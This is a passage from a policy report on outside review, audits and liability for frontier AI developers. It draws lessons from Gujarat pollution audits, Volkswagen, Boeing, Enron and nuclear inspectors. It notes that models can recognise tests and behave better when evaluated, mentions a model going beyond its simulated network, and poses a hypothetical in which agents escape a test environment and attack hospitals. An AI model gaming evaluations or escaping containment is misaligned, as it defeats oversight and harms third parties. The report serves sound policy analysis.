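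Developers release new models every few months, while an agency such as the Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide. OpenAI's proposal would let a company go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

If five developers each released a model every two months and every review lasted 30 days, CAISI would handle 30 reviews a year, with two or three under way at any time. With its maximum of 43 experts all assigned to reviews, CAISI could put about 17 people on each, but nobody would be free to write new tests.

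Companies were reportedly told to submit models to the White House process when the models were nearly ready for launch. This timing makes officials more likely to test the version customers will get, but it leaves developers little time to fix a serious fault.

Delaying a model's release has drawbacks. When the government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6 in June, OpenAI objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders" and others. The point about defenders is the strongest, because attackers can keep using older models while a hospital waits for a better one to find flaws in its systems.

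Extra safeguards can also inconvenience users long after a model returns. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

Whether a review is worth these costs depends on how much harm it might prevent. Suppose a two-week wait costs users and defenders $1 billion, and the review would halve the chance of a $500 billion catastrophe. The wait is worthwhile if the chance without the review is above 0.4%, because halving it would then save more than $1 billion in expected harm. Giving trusted defenders access first, as Sexton recommends, lowers the cost of waiting but requires somebody to choose the defenders.

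### Do checks favour large firms?

Sceptics argue that compulsory checks protect the biggest companies, which can most easily afford them. OpenAI promised in its proposal not to lock today's industry structure into law. Khan replies that audits and evaluations could still act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that is about to become a frontier developer.

Thresholds exempt most small companies from audits. In Illinois, the audit duty applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins. A $5 million audit would cost a company just above that threshold 1% of its revenue, compared with 0.05% for a company with $10 billion in revenue. That difference seems too small to keep a serious competitor out of the market.

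Secret rules may do more damage. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft of the White House framework, while officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest developers (Stan, 2026, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*).

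The framework reportedly covers closed models but not open-weight ones, whose weights anyone can download. Some smaller developers expect to catch up faster with fewer rules to follow, but others fear that customers will prefer products that seem to have the government's approval.

### Political discretion over release

Officials could have enough staff and good tests and still treat companies unfairly. Two episodes in the summer of 2026 raised this concern.

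Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and gave Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June, the US government ordered it by letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not immediately check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

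Prior testing had not protected Anthropic. The company had worked with the US government and AISI to attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, but according to Sexton, the officials who received Amazon's warning had taken no part in that work. He also asks whether the administration would have done the same to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which he considers similarly capable. Sexton has no proof that Anthropic's recent falling-out with the Department of War influenced the order, but the suspicion is hard to dismiss because the government did not explain its decision.

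Anthropic wants Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

The second episode began while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began with 20 partners, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). CAISI ran more tests, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, about two weeks later.

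Officials gave conflicting accounts of whether the government was approving models. According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, a White House official said of GPT-5.6 that "No such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The request to OpenAI had no legal force, but it came only 13 days after the order against Anthropic.

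The framework that followed could have replaced these improvised decisions with known rules, but the White House shared it only with participating companies, which discussed it with officials on 4 August. Nolan reports that it covers closed, "state-of-the-art" models that pose national security risks, but a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition.

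Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October, the government said it was withholding all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that these include the seven-page framework, dated 31 July. The government withheld the framework under exemptions for classified material, secrets protected by other laws, and privileged internal discussions.

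Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also regards the secret framework as licensing in practice and expects it to be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. A Semafor columnist explains the secrecy more charitably, saying the government has little to hide because it hasn't yet worked out how to evaluate these models. That might explain why the rules are vague, but not why companies that weren't included in the discussions cannot read them.

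One good reason to keep some tests secret is that developers who had seen a test could train a model to pass it. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, published by Tech Policy Press, accepts this and thinks review before release is reasonable in principle. She points out that export rules for encryption have long stated the key lengths they cover, while the government's methods of assessment stayed classified. AI rules could similarly name the abilities that trigger a review.

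De Mooy also wants a written reason for each decision, a right of appeal and yearly figures on reviews and their outcomes. If a review runs out of time, she would let the company release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. About 100 organisations had been given restricted access by August, but officials had published no criteria for choosing them.

### Legal obstacles in the United States

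Congress can override state access laws through preemption. A draft federal bill known as the Great American AI Act would override state rules on model development for three years. Newsweek notes that the bill could conflict with parts of California's proposals, but nobody has formally introduced it. If it passed in its current form, AB 1's evaluators might lose their authority, while attorneys general could still sue under general consumer law.

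Khan worries mainly that if Congress overrides the states before CAISI has working standards, developers could spend years under neither system. President Trump's administration also opposes state regulation of AI developers. That opposition cannot cancel a state law by itself, and Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois went ahead despite it.

The Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, could also restrict inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed a warrant if a business refused them entry. This warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case, because inspectors can get it by showing that they are following a neutral inspection plan. The court makes an exception for closely regulated industries, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) it said it had recognised only four: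 alcohol, firearms, mining and car scrapyards.

A developer could argue that an embedded evaluator who reads its security alerts every day is conducting a continuous search without a warrant. California might reply that frontier AI is dangerous enough to join the list of closely regulated industries, but an industry with so few rules is a weak candidate. Courts have not ruled on this question for AB 1, which is still a bill. Legislators could make the bill easier to defend by letting a company challenge a demand before a judge without first risking a penalty, a protection the hotels in *Patel* lacked. Illinois faces less legal risk because developers there hire their own auditors.

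Developers could also object that compulsory reports violate their freedom of speech. The Supreme Court held in *Zauderer* (1985) that a state may require businesses to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in their advertising. But in 2024, the federal appeals court that covers California found in *X Corp. v. Bonta* that the state probably could not make social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it reached the same conclusion about a duty to assess whether online services might expose children to harmful material. Both were early rulings on whether the challengers were likely to win.

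A developer could compare those duties to being forced to give an opinion about catastrophic risk. The state could answer that whether a model can break into a computer network is a fact about a product. That answer works well for test results and incident dates, but less well for the FRONTIER Act's requirement to weigh a model's benefits against its dangers, which calls for an opinion. A right of access may be easier to defend against a free-speech challenge than a duty to write reports, because letting an evaluator run a test does not make the developer say anything.

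## What do other industries show?

Regulators in older industries have dealt with some of these obstacles, including auditors who depend on the companies they check and products that change faster than officials can follow. The most reliable evidence from these industries comes from a randomised trial in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began requiring highly polluting factories to submit an audit to the state's pollution regulator every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure air and water pollution.

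Under the court's safeguards, auditors had to be recertified every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for filing false reports. But the factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, when a proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

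Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random
- the auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund
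- engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks
- in the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000

The researchers also repeated some readings at plants under the old rules. Auditors at these plants had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, the auditors reported only 7% of readings over the limit, while the researchers found 59% over it. The new rules made false passes about 80% less likely. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not come from hiring better auditors.

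Pollution also fell, by 28% according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. This figure is less certain than the one for false reports, because the estimated effect shrank by almost half when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1% of readings. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

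Honest audits mainly changed the behaviour of the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator was most likely to act against them. It threatened to close plants, or had their power cut off, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015, using software so that neither auditors nor officials choose who checks whom. The trial could not show how much each of the four changes contributed. It also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers who repeat the readings might eventually collude with the auditors.

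Illinois's planned audits of AI developers resemble Gujarat's old system, because each developer will choose and pay its own auditor. The trial gives good reason to expect lenient reports in Illinois. It also suggests that paying auditors from a central fund would not be enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes reinforce one another, since a factory could still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeated the readings.

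Repeat checks would be harder for AI. If no one cheats, two readings from the same chimney a few days apart should roughly agree. But two honest evaluators may get very different results from the same model if one is better at drawing out its abilities, so a regulator could not treat the difference as proof of cheating. Repeat checks would work better on questions of fact, such as whether a developer ran the tests it had promised or left incidents out of its reports.

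Random assignment also gives less protection when there are few auditors. The Gujarat trial had about 40 audit firms, whereas only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit audits of AI developers.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Repeating a test does not help if the product behaves differently during tests. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that could detect an official emissions test. The software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted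 nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

Routine official tests missed Volkswagen's emissions cheating for years. Then the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from two Volkswagens and a BMW on the road. Their results prompted the EPA and the California Air Resources Board to investigate, as the board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* describes.

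After outsiders raised the alarm, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars to update their software, but California's engineers tested the cars again and still found too much pollution. The regulators then made clear that they would not approve the company's 2016 diesel models for sale without an explanation. Only under that threat did Volkswagen admit the deception, in early September 2015. The EPA issued a formal notice of violation on 18 September.

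In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three federal crimes and pay a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion, along with $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. It had already agreed to civil settlements worth up to $14.7 billion, mostly to buy back cars and compensate their owners. American courts sent two employees to prison, one for seven years.

The criminal penalty alone was 2,800 times the most that SB 53 allows for one violation. The prospect of penalties on this scale did not stop the company from cheating for years. The most likely reason is that the people involved did not expect to be caught, since the official tests were unlikely to expose the cheating.

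The comparison with AI is close in that models can also recognise tests, but it may understate the problem. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software deliberately, so investigators could look for instructions, emails and people who knew. A model could learn to behave better when tested without anybody at the company intending it, and even an honest developer might not know.

Independent road testing is harder to copy for AI. The university researchers in West Virginia could drive a Volkswagen without the company's permission, but outsiders cannot test a model that a developer uses only internally. Even after release, the developer can close a researcher's account. The closest equivalent to a road test would be for outsiders to examine a random sample of a model's ordinary work, including internal work, with customers' private details removed. They would then have to decide what counts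 as bad behaviour, whereas the Volkswagen researchers could compare measured emissions with a legal limit.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

American aircraft makers need approval from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before airlines can fly a new design. But the FAA lets some of the manufacturers' employees do part of the certification work on its behalf. The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017. After two of the planes crashed, investigations criticised this delegation for weakening the FAA's oversight.

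The plane had new software, called MCAS, that could push its nose down automatically. During development, Boeing expanded the conditions in which MCAS could operate. Two Boeing employees misled the FAA about the changes, according to the criminal charge that the company later admitted. FAA officials deciding what pilots needed to learn therefore relied on an outdated description, and the pilots' manuals left MCAS out.

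A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. Pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS caused both crashes, according to the federal appeals court ruling *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (5th Cir. 2026).

The FAA also failed to use its powers between the crashes. In December 2018, it estimated that without a fix the design could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. It kept the plane in service while Boeing worked on new software, and grounded it only on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and two days after China had grounded it.

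The criminal case against Boeing went through several stages. In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States, but agreed to defer the case in a $2.5 billion settlement. Most of that money went to airlines, and only $243.6 million was a criminal fine. The Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company* records what followed:

| Date | Step in the criminal case |
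|---|---|
| May 2024 | Prosecutors decide that Boeing broke the 2021 agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme against fraud |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty |
| December 2024 | The judge rejects the plea deal |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors agree not to prosecute if Boeing meets new conditions |
| November 2025 | The judge dismisses the charge at the prosecutors' request |

Under the 2025 agreement, Boeing must pay or invest another $1.1 billion in fines, compensation for families, and safety and quality measures. Fortune (2025) reported that the company could choose its own compliance consultant. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the case even though he thought the agreement "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for public safety, according to FlightGlobal.

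Some of the victims' families appealed. The Fifth Circuit rejected their petitions on 31 March 2026 and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). So Boeing has no criminal conviction over the crashes, although prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the agreement. A jury acquitted the one Boeing pilot who stood trial. Civil suits have continued, and in August 2026 a federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer who died in the Ethiopian crash (Law360, *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*).

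The grounding lasted 20 months in the United States and cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, some 18 times the value of the 2025 agreement. A company that fears a regulator's power to stop sales may therefore take more care than one that fears only a criminal fine. But Boeing could reasonably have doubted that the FAA would use that power, since the agency had hesitated even after 189 deaths.

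Frontier AI companies do even more of their own checking than Boeing did. Their evaluators face the same danger of relying on an outdated description. Developers change their models and safeguards more often than Boeing changed MCAS, so evaluators need a right to hear about significant changes. The FRONTIER Act's continuous assessments would help if developers reported changes honestly.

### Enron and its auditor

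Enron, an American energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits by almost $600 million over several years. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen had earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Challenging the accounts would have put all of that income at risk.

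As investigators closed in, Andersen's staff destroyed documents about Enron. In June 2002, a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but by then almost nothing was left of the business.

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and can fine them. The law also restricted the consulting work auditors could sell to the companies they audited. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the federal securities regulator wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it.

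American companies therefore continued to choose and pay their auditors, as factories had in Gujarat, but a regulator now oversaw the auditors. The board's inspections show that it was needed and that much of the problem remains. In 2023, inspectors found that auditors had failed to gather enough evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits reviewed. The rate for all audits was probably lower, because inspectors often pick riskier ones. A weak audit also does not mean that the accounts were wrong.

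The reform offers a way to supervise AI auditors that Illinois has not yet adopted. A state could also bar auditors from selling safety advice to developers they audit, and scrutinise research partnerships in the same way.

A regulator of AI auditors would need to be willing to ban one. That was difficult even in accounting, where Andersen's collapse left four large firms to audit most of the biggest companies. If only three organisations could audit a frontier developer, banning one would leave two. Duflo and colleagues say that a few large auditors should have more reason to protect their reputations, but that recent American history shows this incentive isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

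### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

AB 1's embedded evaluators have a precedent in the resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The programme began as a trial in 1974, and by 1978 there were 20 inspectors at nuclear plants. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up its expansion, and by 1981 every operating plant had resident inspectors, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

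The NRC generally assigns two inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. The United States has more than 50 operating plants, so it needs over 100 inspectors. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, inspectors also work at reactors under construction. This is the nearest equivalent to watching an AI model during training.

Federal rules give these inspectors the same immediate access to a plant as its regular employees have and forbid the company from warning staff that an inspector is coming. The inspectors report what they find to the NRC, which can fine the company or order it to shut down a reactor.

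To keep its inspectors independent, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits their time at any one plant to seven years, requires them to disclose any earlier relationship with people who work there, and says they should avoid social events that involve plant staff (NRC, 2022).

The limit was once five years, but the NRC (1997) found that its inspectors had become less experienced, that more of them had left in each of the past four years, and that it could not train replacements fast enough. It linked these problems to the difficulty of keeping inspectors objective without losing their expertise. Recruitment still needs attention, and the NRC's *Resident Inspector Retention and Recruitment Program Monitoring and Assessment* (2024) sets out indicators for tracking it.

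Inspectors can also miss a serious danger at the plant where they work. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin inner lining still held back the high-pressure water. The corrosion had developed over several years while resident inspectors were on site.

NRC staff had wanted the reactor shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The plant's operator later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information about the lid, and paid $28 million under an agreement that deferred criminal prosecution. Daily access did not help the inspectors because they relied on the company's account of a part of the reactor they rarely saw. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer could make the same mistake by never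 searching the developer's logs.

Placing two or three evaluators at each of five frontier developers would take only 10 to 15 people, but their job would be harder than a nuclear inspector's. A reactor's design changes little over decades, so an inspector's knowledge stays useful for a whole posting, while an AI evaluator might face a new model every two months. California would need to give evaluators time away from the company to keep up with research, and perhaps let them stay longer than the year or two that would best protect their independence.

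### What AI regulators would lack

Inspectors in the other industries could usually compare what they found with a settled standard. Gujarat's limit for airborne particles was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a reading of 300 broke it however the factory's managers defined pollution. AI regulators have no such number for a model's overall danger, but a rule that keeps test agents off the internet would be similarly clear.

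Harm from AI is also harder to measure. Regulators could add up the extra pollution from Volkswagen's cars, but AI developers have no common way of counting losses of control, so a fall in the number recorded could mean that systems are safer or just that fewer incidents are being reported.

The speed of AI development leaves evaluators less time, but it can also help developers correct mistakes faster. Boeing needed 20 months to get the 737 MAX back into service in the United States, while Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public 19 days after switching it off. A developer can update every copy of a model on its own servers at once, whereas Volkswagen had to buy back or repair hundreds of thousands of cars. This advantage disappears if the developer has published the model's weights or somebody has stolen them.

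AI regulators also have few companies and few comparable failures to study. Duflo and colleagues could run their trial because Gujarat had hundreds of similar plants. If California placed evaluators in three frontier developers and left two alone, a difference of a few incidents between the groups could easily be chance. Researchers might do better to have outsiders monitor a random half of each company's test runs and compare how often staff stopped dangerous behaviour in time. With thousands of runs, they could learn within months whether outside monitoring helped with common failures, though not whether it would prevent a catastrophe.

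## How do access and prosecution affect each other?

An outside monitor who stops a dangerous test run also leaves a record of it, which a prosecutor or an injured person could later use in court. This legal risk gives the company a reason to act on warnings, but also a reason to keep monitors out or make sure that nobody writes their warnings down.

### Audit findings as evidence

Illinois's mandatory audits will produce such records every year. From 2028, each auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe and explain any material departures, and assess the company's internal controls, including the authority it gives the senior staff responsible. The attorney general can read the report, while the public gets a high-level summary, according to *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy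 and Consumer Protection.

Suppose a developer promises in its safety framework to test every model for knowledge of biological weapons, then skips one model to meet a launch date. If nobody is harmed, no victim will complain and a prosecutor has no reason to send a subpoena. But a competent auditor would notice the missing test, and the attorney general could seek a civil penalty. If the developer skipped the test again and somebody used the next model in an attack, the first audit report would be strong evidence that the developer's managers had known about the lapse.

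The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill, would explicitly link access to prosecution by having CAISI refer problems that auditors find to the federal attorney general. An early version of California's SB 53 would also have sent audit results to the state's attorney general, but legislators removed the audits.

Audits can also help a court decide how careful a developer should have been, which is hard while there are few decided cases. If auditors all apply a published standard, a judge can compare the company's conduct with it. SB 813, California's 2026 law on verification organisations, rules out holding anyone liable solely for failing to meet one of the state's standards, but it appears to let victims cite the standard alongside other evidence.

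### Penalties for misleading an evaluator

An evaluator who works by invitation has little protection against a dishonest answer unless lying carries a penalty. Like SB 53, New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a similar good-faith exception. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes a similar ban in Illinois.

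New York's wording seems to cover a lie told privately to an evaluator, because it is not limited to public statements. But only large developers face the civil penalty, and even they might rather risk $1 million than reveal a fault that would delay a major release.

Refusing to answer is different from lying. New York gives evaluators no right of access, so a developer can turn them away. Illinois entitles auditors to whatever material they reasonably need, so a developer that shut them out would presumably violate the Act.

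Under US federal law, anyone who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can go to prison for up to five years. This probably covers answers to CAISI, even though its tests are voluntary. A lie to METR, a private organisation, would not usually break this law. After Enron's auditor shredded documents, Congress also set a maximum sentence of 20 years for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation. The European Commission can fine a developer as heavily for supplying misleading information as for refusing access.

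Enforcement can even create access. In 2012, the Federal Trade Commission settled a civil case against Facebook with an order requiring outside assessments of its privacy practices every two years for 20 years. The accounting firm PwC reported in 2017 that Facebook's privacy controls were working. Yet during the period PwC covered, Facebook had learned that data on millions of users had reached Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The assessments were not enough without a regulator willing to doubt a favourable report. The commission opened a new investigation, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty for violating the order.

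### How fear of lawsuits affects candour

The best evidence on candour comes from companies that have suffered data breaches. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), by Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods, draws on interviews with lawyers, investigators and insurers. It found that lawyers often take charge of the investigation so that the company can later claim the findings are confidential legal advice. Some tell the investigators to leave recommendations out of their report, or not to write a report at all, which leaves the company's own engineers with less to learn from.

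The lawyers' caution is understandable. In 2020, a federal court ordered Capital One to give customers who were suing it an outside firm's report on a data breach at the bank.

Frontier developers have the same incentives, though nobody has yet measured the effect on them. OpenAI staff who know that Alabama demanded the name of everyone who had raised a safety concern may hesitate to raise one. Developers can also limit what outsiders say about them. Brundage and colleagues report that evaluators usually work under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of an assessment.

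Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying what an auditor must put in writing, as Illinois has done. They could also copy the American rule for air accident investigations, which keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about a crash out of civil suits for damages but lets the parties use the underlying facts. An AI law could keep an evaluator's opinion about blame out of court while letting victims use test results and logs. It would have to treat an evaluator's warning as a fact that victims can use in court, or companies could safely ignore warnings.

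### SB 813 and the liability shield

SB 813 originally aimed to reward companies for accepting audits. Under the March 2025 version, a private organisation chosen by the attorney general could certify an AI model. If the model then injured someone or damaged property, certification would be an affirmative defence, which defeats a civil claim if the defendant proves it. The only exception was for intentional misconduct.

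Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* presented the bill as a preventive approach that rewarded early cooperation and made the law more predictable for developers. Voluntary audits need some incentive, because without one the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to pass.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) set out the case against. It gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the software's developer. Users of a certified product would also have a reason not to look for dangers, because knowing about them might help a victim prove intent. Organisations competing to sell certificates would be tempted to lower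 their standards, and Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of these organisations.

Both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California opposed the bill. The Chamber thought terms such as "heightened care" were too vague. The Consumer Attorneys argued that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good safety standards, so the shield would matter most when the standards were bad.

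Legislators weakened the protection in stages. By May 2025, they had replaced the defence with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Victims could rebut it with admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). In October, Fathom co-founder Andrew Freedman said in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) that the next version would change the type of legal protection. In January 2026, the provisions listed in the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) included no legal protection, and TechNet, an industry group, complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

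One sentence about liability returned in July 2026 and stayed in the law Newsom signed. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the fact that someone has performed an audit to a state standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a civil suit over harm from AI. The sentence applies whether or not the company passed, so a victim could cite a bad audit just as a developer could cite a good one. If the Consumer Attorneys were right about what courts could already do, the sentence changes little.

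The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a separate bill from the state's audit law, would protect developers from liability for harms that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage, unless they acted intentionally or recklessly. A developer could qualify by publishing and following a safety protocol and publishing a report when it released the model. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by letting a federal agency evaluate its models, regardless of what the agency found.

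That bill is wrong to offer protection from liability for the largest harms, because the threat of damages is already too weak for them, as Shavell's analysis implies.

### An ignored warning under four rules

Suppose an evaluator examines a Californian developer in March and approves its safety measures overall, but warns that agents could escape from its test environment. Better isolation would cost $20 million this year. It would cut the chance of an attack on hospitals that would do $400 million of harm from 10% to 2%, reducing expected harm by $32 million. The developer ignores the warning. In June, its agents escape and attack the hospitals, which sue for damages.

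Before deciding, the developer would have compared the $20 million with what it stood to save in damages. The precaution saves the developer money on average if it has more than a 62.5% chance of having to compensate the hospitals, because 62.5% of $32 million is $20 million. The chances in the table are assumptions.

| Legal rule | The developer's position in court | Chance of paying | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $20 million to the developer? |
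|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audit duty | It invited the evaluator, who may have given the warning by phone | 40% | $12.8 million | No |
| Compulsory audit with no special legal effect | The hospitals can use the dated report as ordinary evidence | 80% | $25.6 million | Yes |
| Audit creates a rebuttable presumption of care | The court assumes the developer was careful until the hospitals produce the warning | 70% | $22.4 million | Yes |
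| Full immunity for certified models | The hospitals must prove intentional misconduct | Almost 0% | Almost nothing | No |

AB 316 stops the developer from blaming its agents, but still lets it argue that the attack was unforeseeable or that somebody else was partly to blame (GovBuddy, *AB 316*). The written warning matters because a developer warned in March would struggle to call an escape in June unforeseeable.

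The presumption works fairly well in this example because the warning is enough to overcome it. But if the certificate is public and the warning is confidential, some hospitals may give up before they find out what the evaluator wrote. If its chance of paying fell below 62.5%, the developer would again save money by doing nothing.

The immunity in SB 813's original version would almost certainly protect the developer from the hospitals' claims, because ignoring a warning is usually careless or reckless rather than intentional. The Illinois bill's shield would not apply to a harm of only $400 million. In a larger attack, the warning might prove that the developer was reckless, and the developer would then lose the shield. SB 813 as enacted is closest to the second row, except that it doesn't require an audit.

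An attorney general would be in a better position than the hospitals. SB 813's early protections covered only claims for injury or property damage, so they would probably not have stopped a civil suit alleging that the company misled the public about its tests.

### Legal protection for researchers

Another kind of safe harbour protects people who look for dangers. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues pointed out that developers' terms of service could deter independent safety research, because a researcher who tried to defeat a model's safeguards risked losing their account or being sued. They asked developers to promise not to suspend or sue people who did such research in good faith and followed rules for disclosing their findings.

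Progress since then has been uneven. In October 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended against exempting AI safety research from the law on bypassing digital locks, partly because it thought the researchers' main difficulties had other causes, such as the companies' own terms. Developers that sign the safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice promise not to retaliate against outside evaluators they give free access after release, if those evaluators follow certain rules.

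Brundage and colleagues want governments and developers to extend protection to auditors as well as researchers, provided the auditors follow established best practices. This condition matters because tests can harm outsiders, as a UK AI Security Institute test did when Mythos 5 went beyond its simulated network. A researcher who reports a flaw responsibly should not have to fear being sued by the developer, but someone whose careless test damages a stranger's computers should still have to pay for the damage.

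### Proposals that combine the two

OpenAI's June 2026 proposal combines mandatory CAISI evaluations with liability. CAISI could not block a release, but the law would preserve liability for severe harms and grant no "blanket safe harbors".

Khan, at the Institute for Security and Technology, calls audits and disclosure the "detection layer" and liability the "consequence layer". Because CAISI could not stop a release, she thinks liability would give the other duties force, yet OpenAI covered it in a single principle. Congress would still have to decide how careful a developer must be, who can sue, and whether following the rules protects a company completely or only counts as evidence of care.

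Khan accepts that liability is weakest against a catastrophe. She suggests that if CAISI missed its deadline, the law could give it a limited extension instead of automatically letting the developer go ahead.

Sexton, at Third Way, wants a much stronger check, in which either CAISI or licensed private verifiers would judge each frontier model before release, and a model that failed could not go on sale. He does not discuss lawsuits. He objects that the FRONTIER Act includes assessments but never requires anyone to decide before release whether to block a model.

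| Proposal | Main backers | Outside check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal framework | OpenAI | Compulsory CAISI evaluation | Liability for severe harms, but no power to block |
| FRONTIER Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Continuous assessment by licensed organisations | Civil penalties, emergency federal orders and criminal penalties for wilfully violating those orders |
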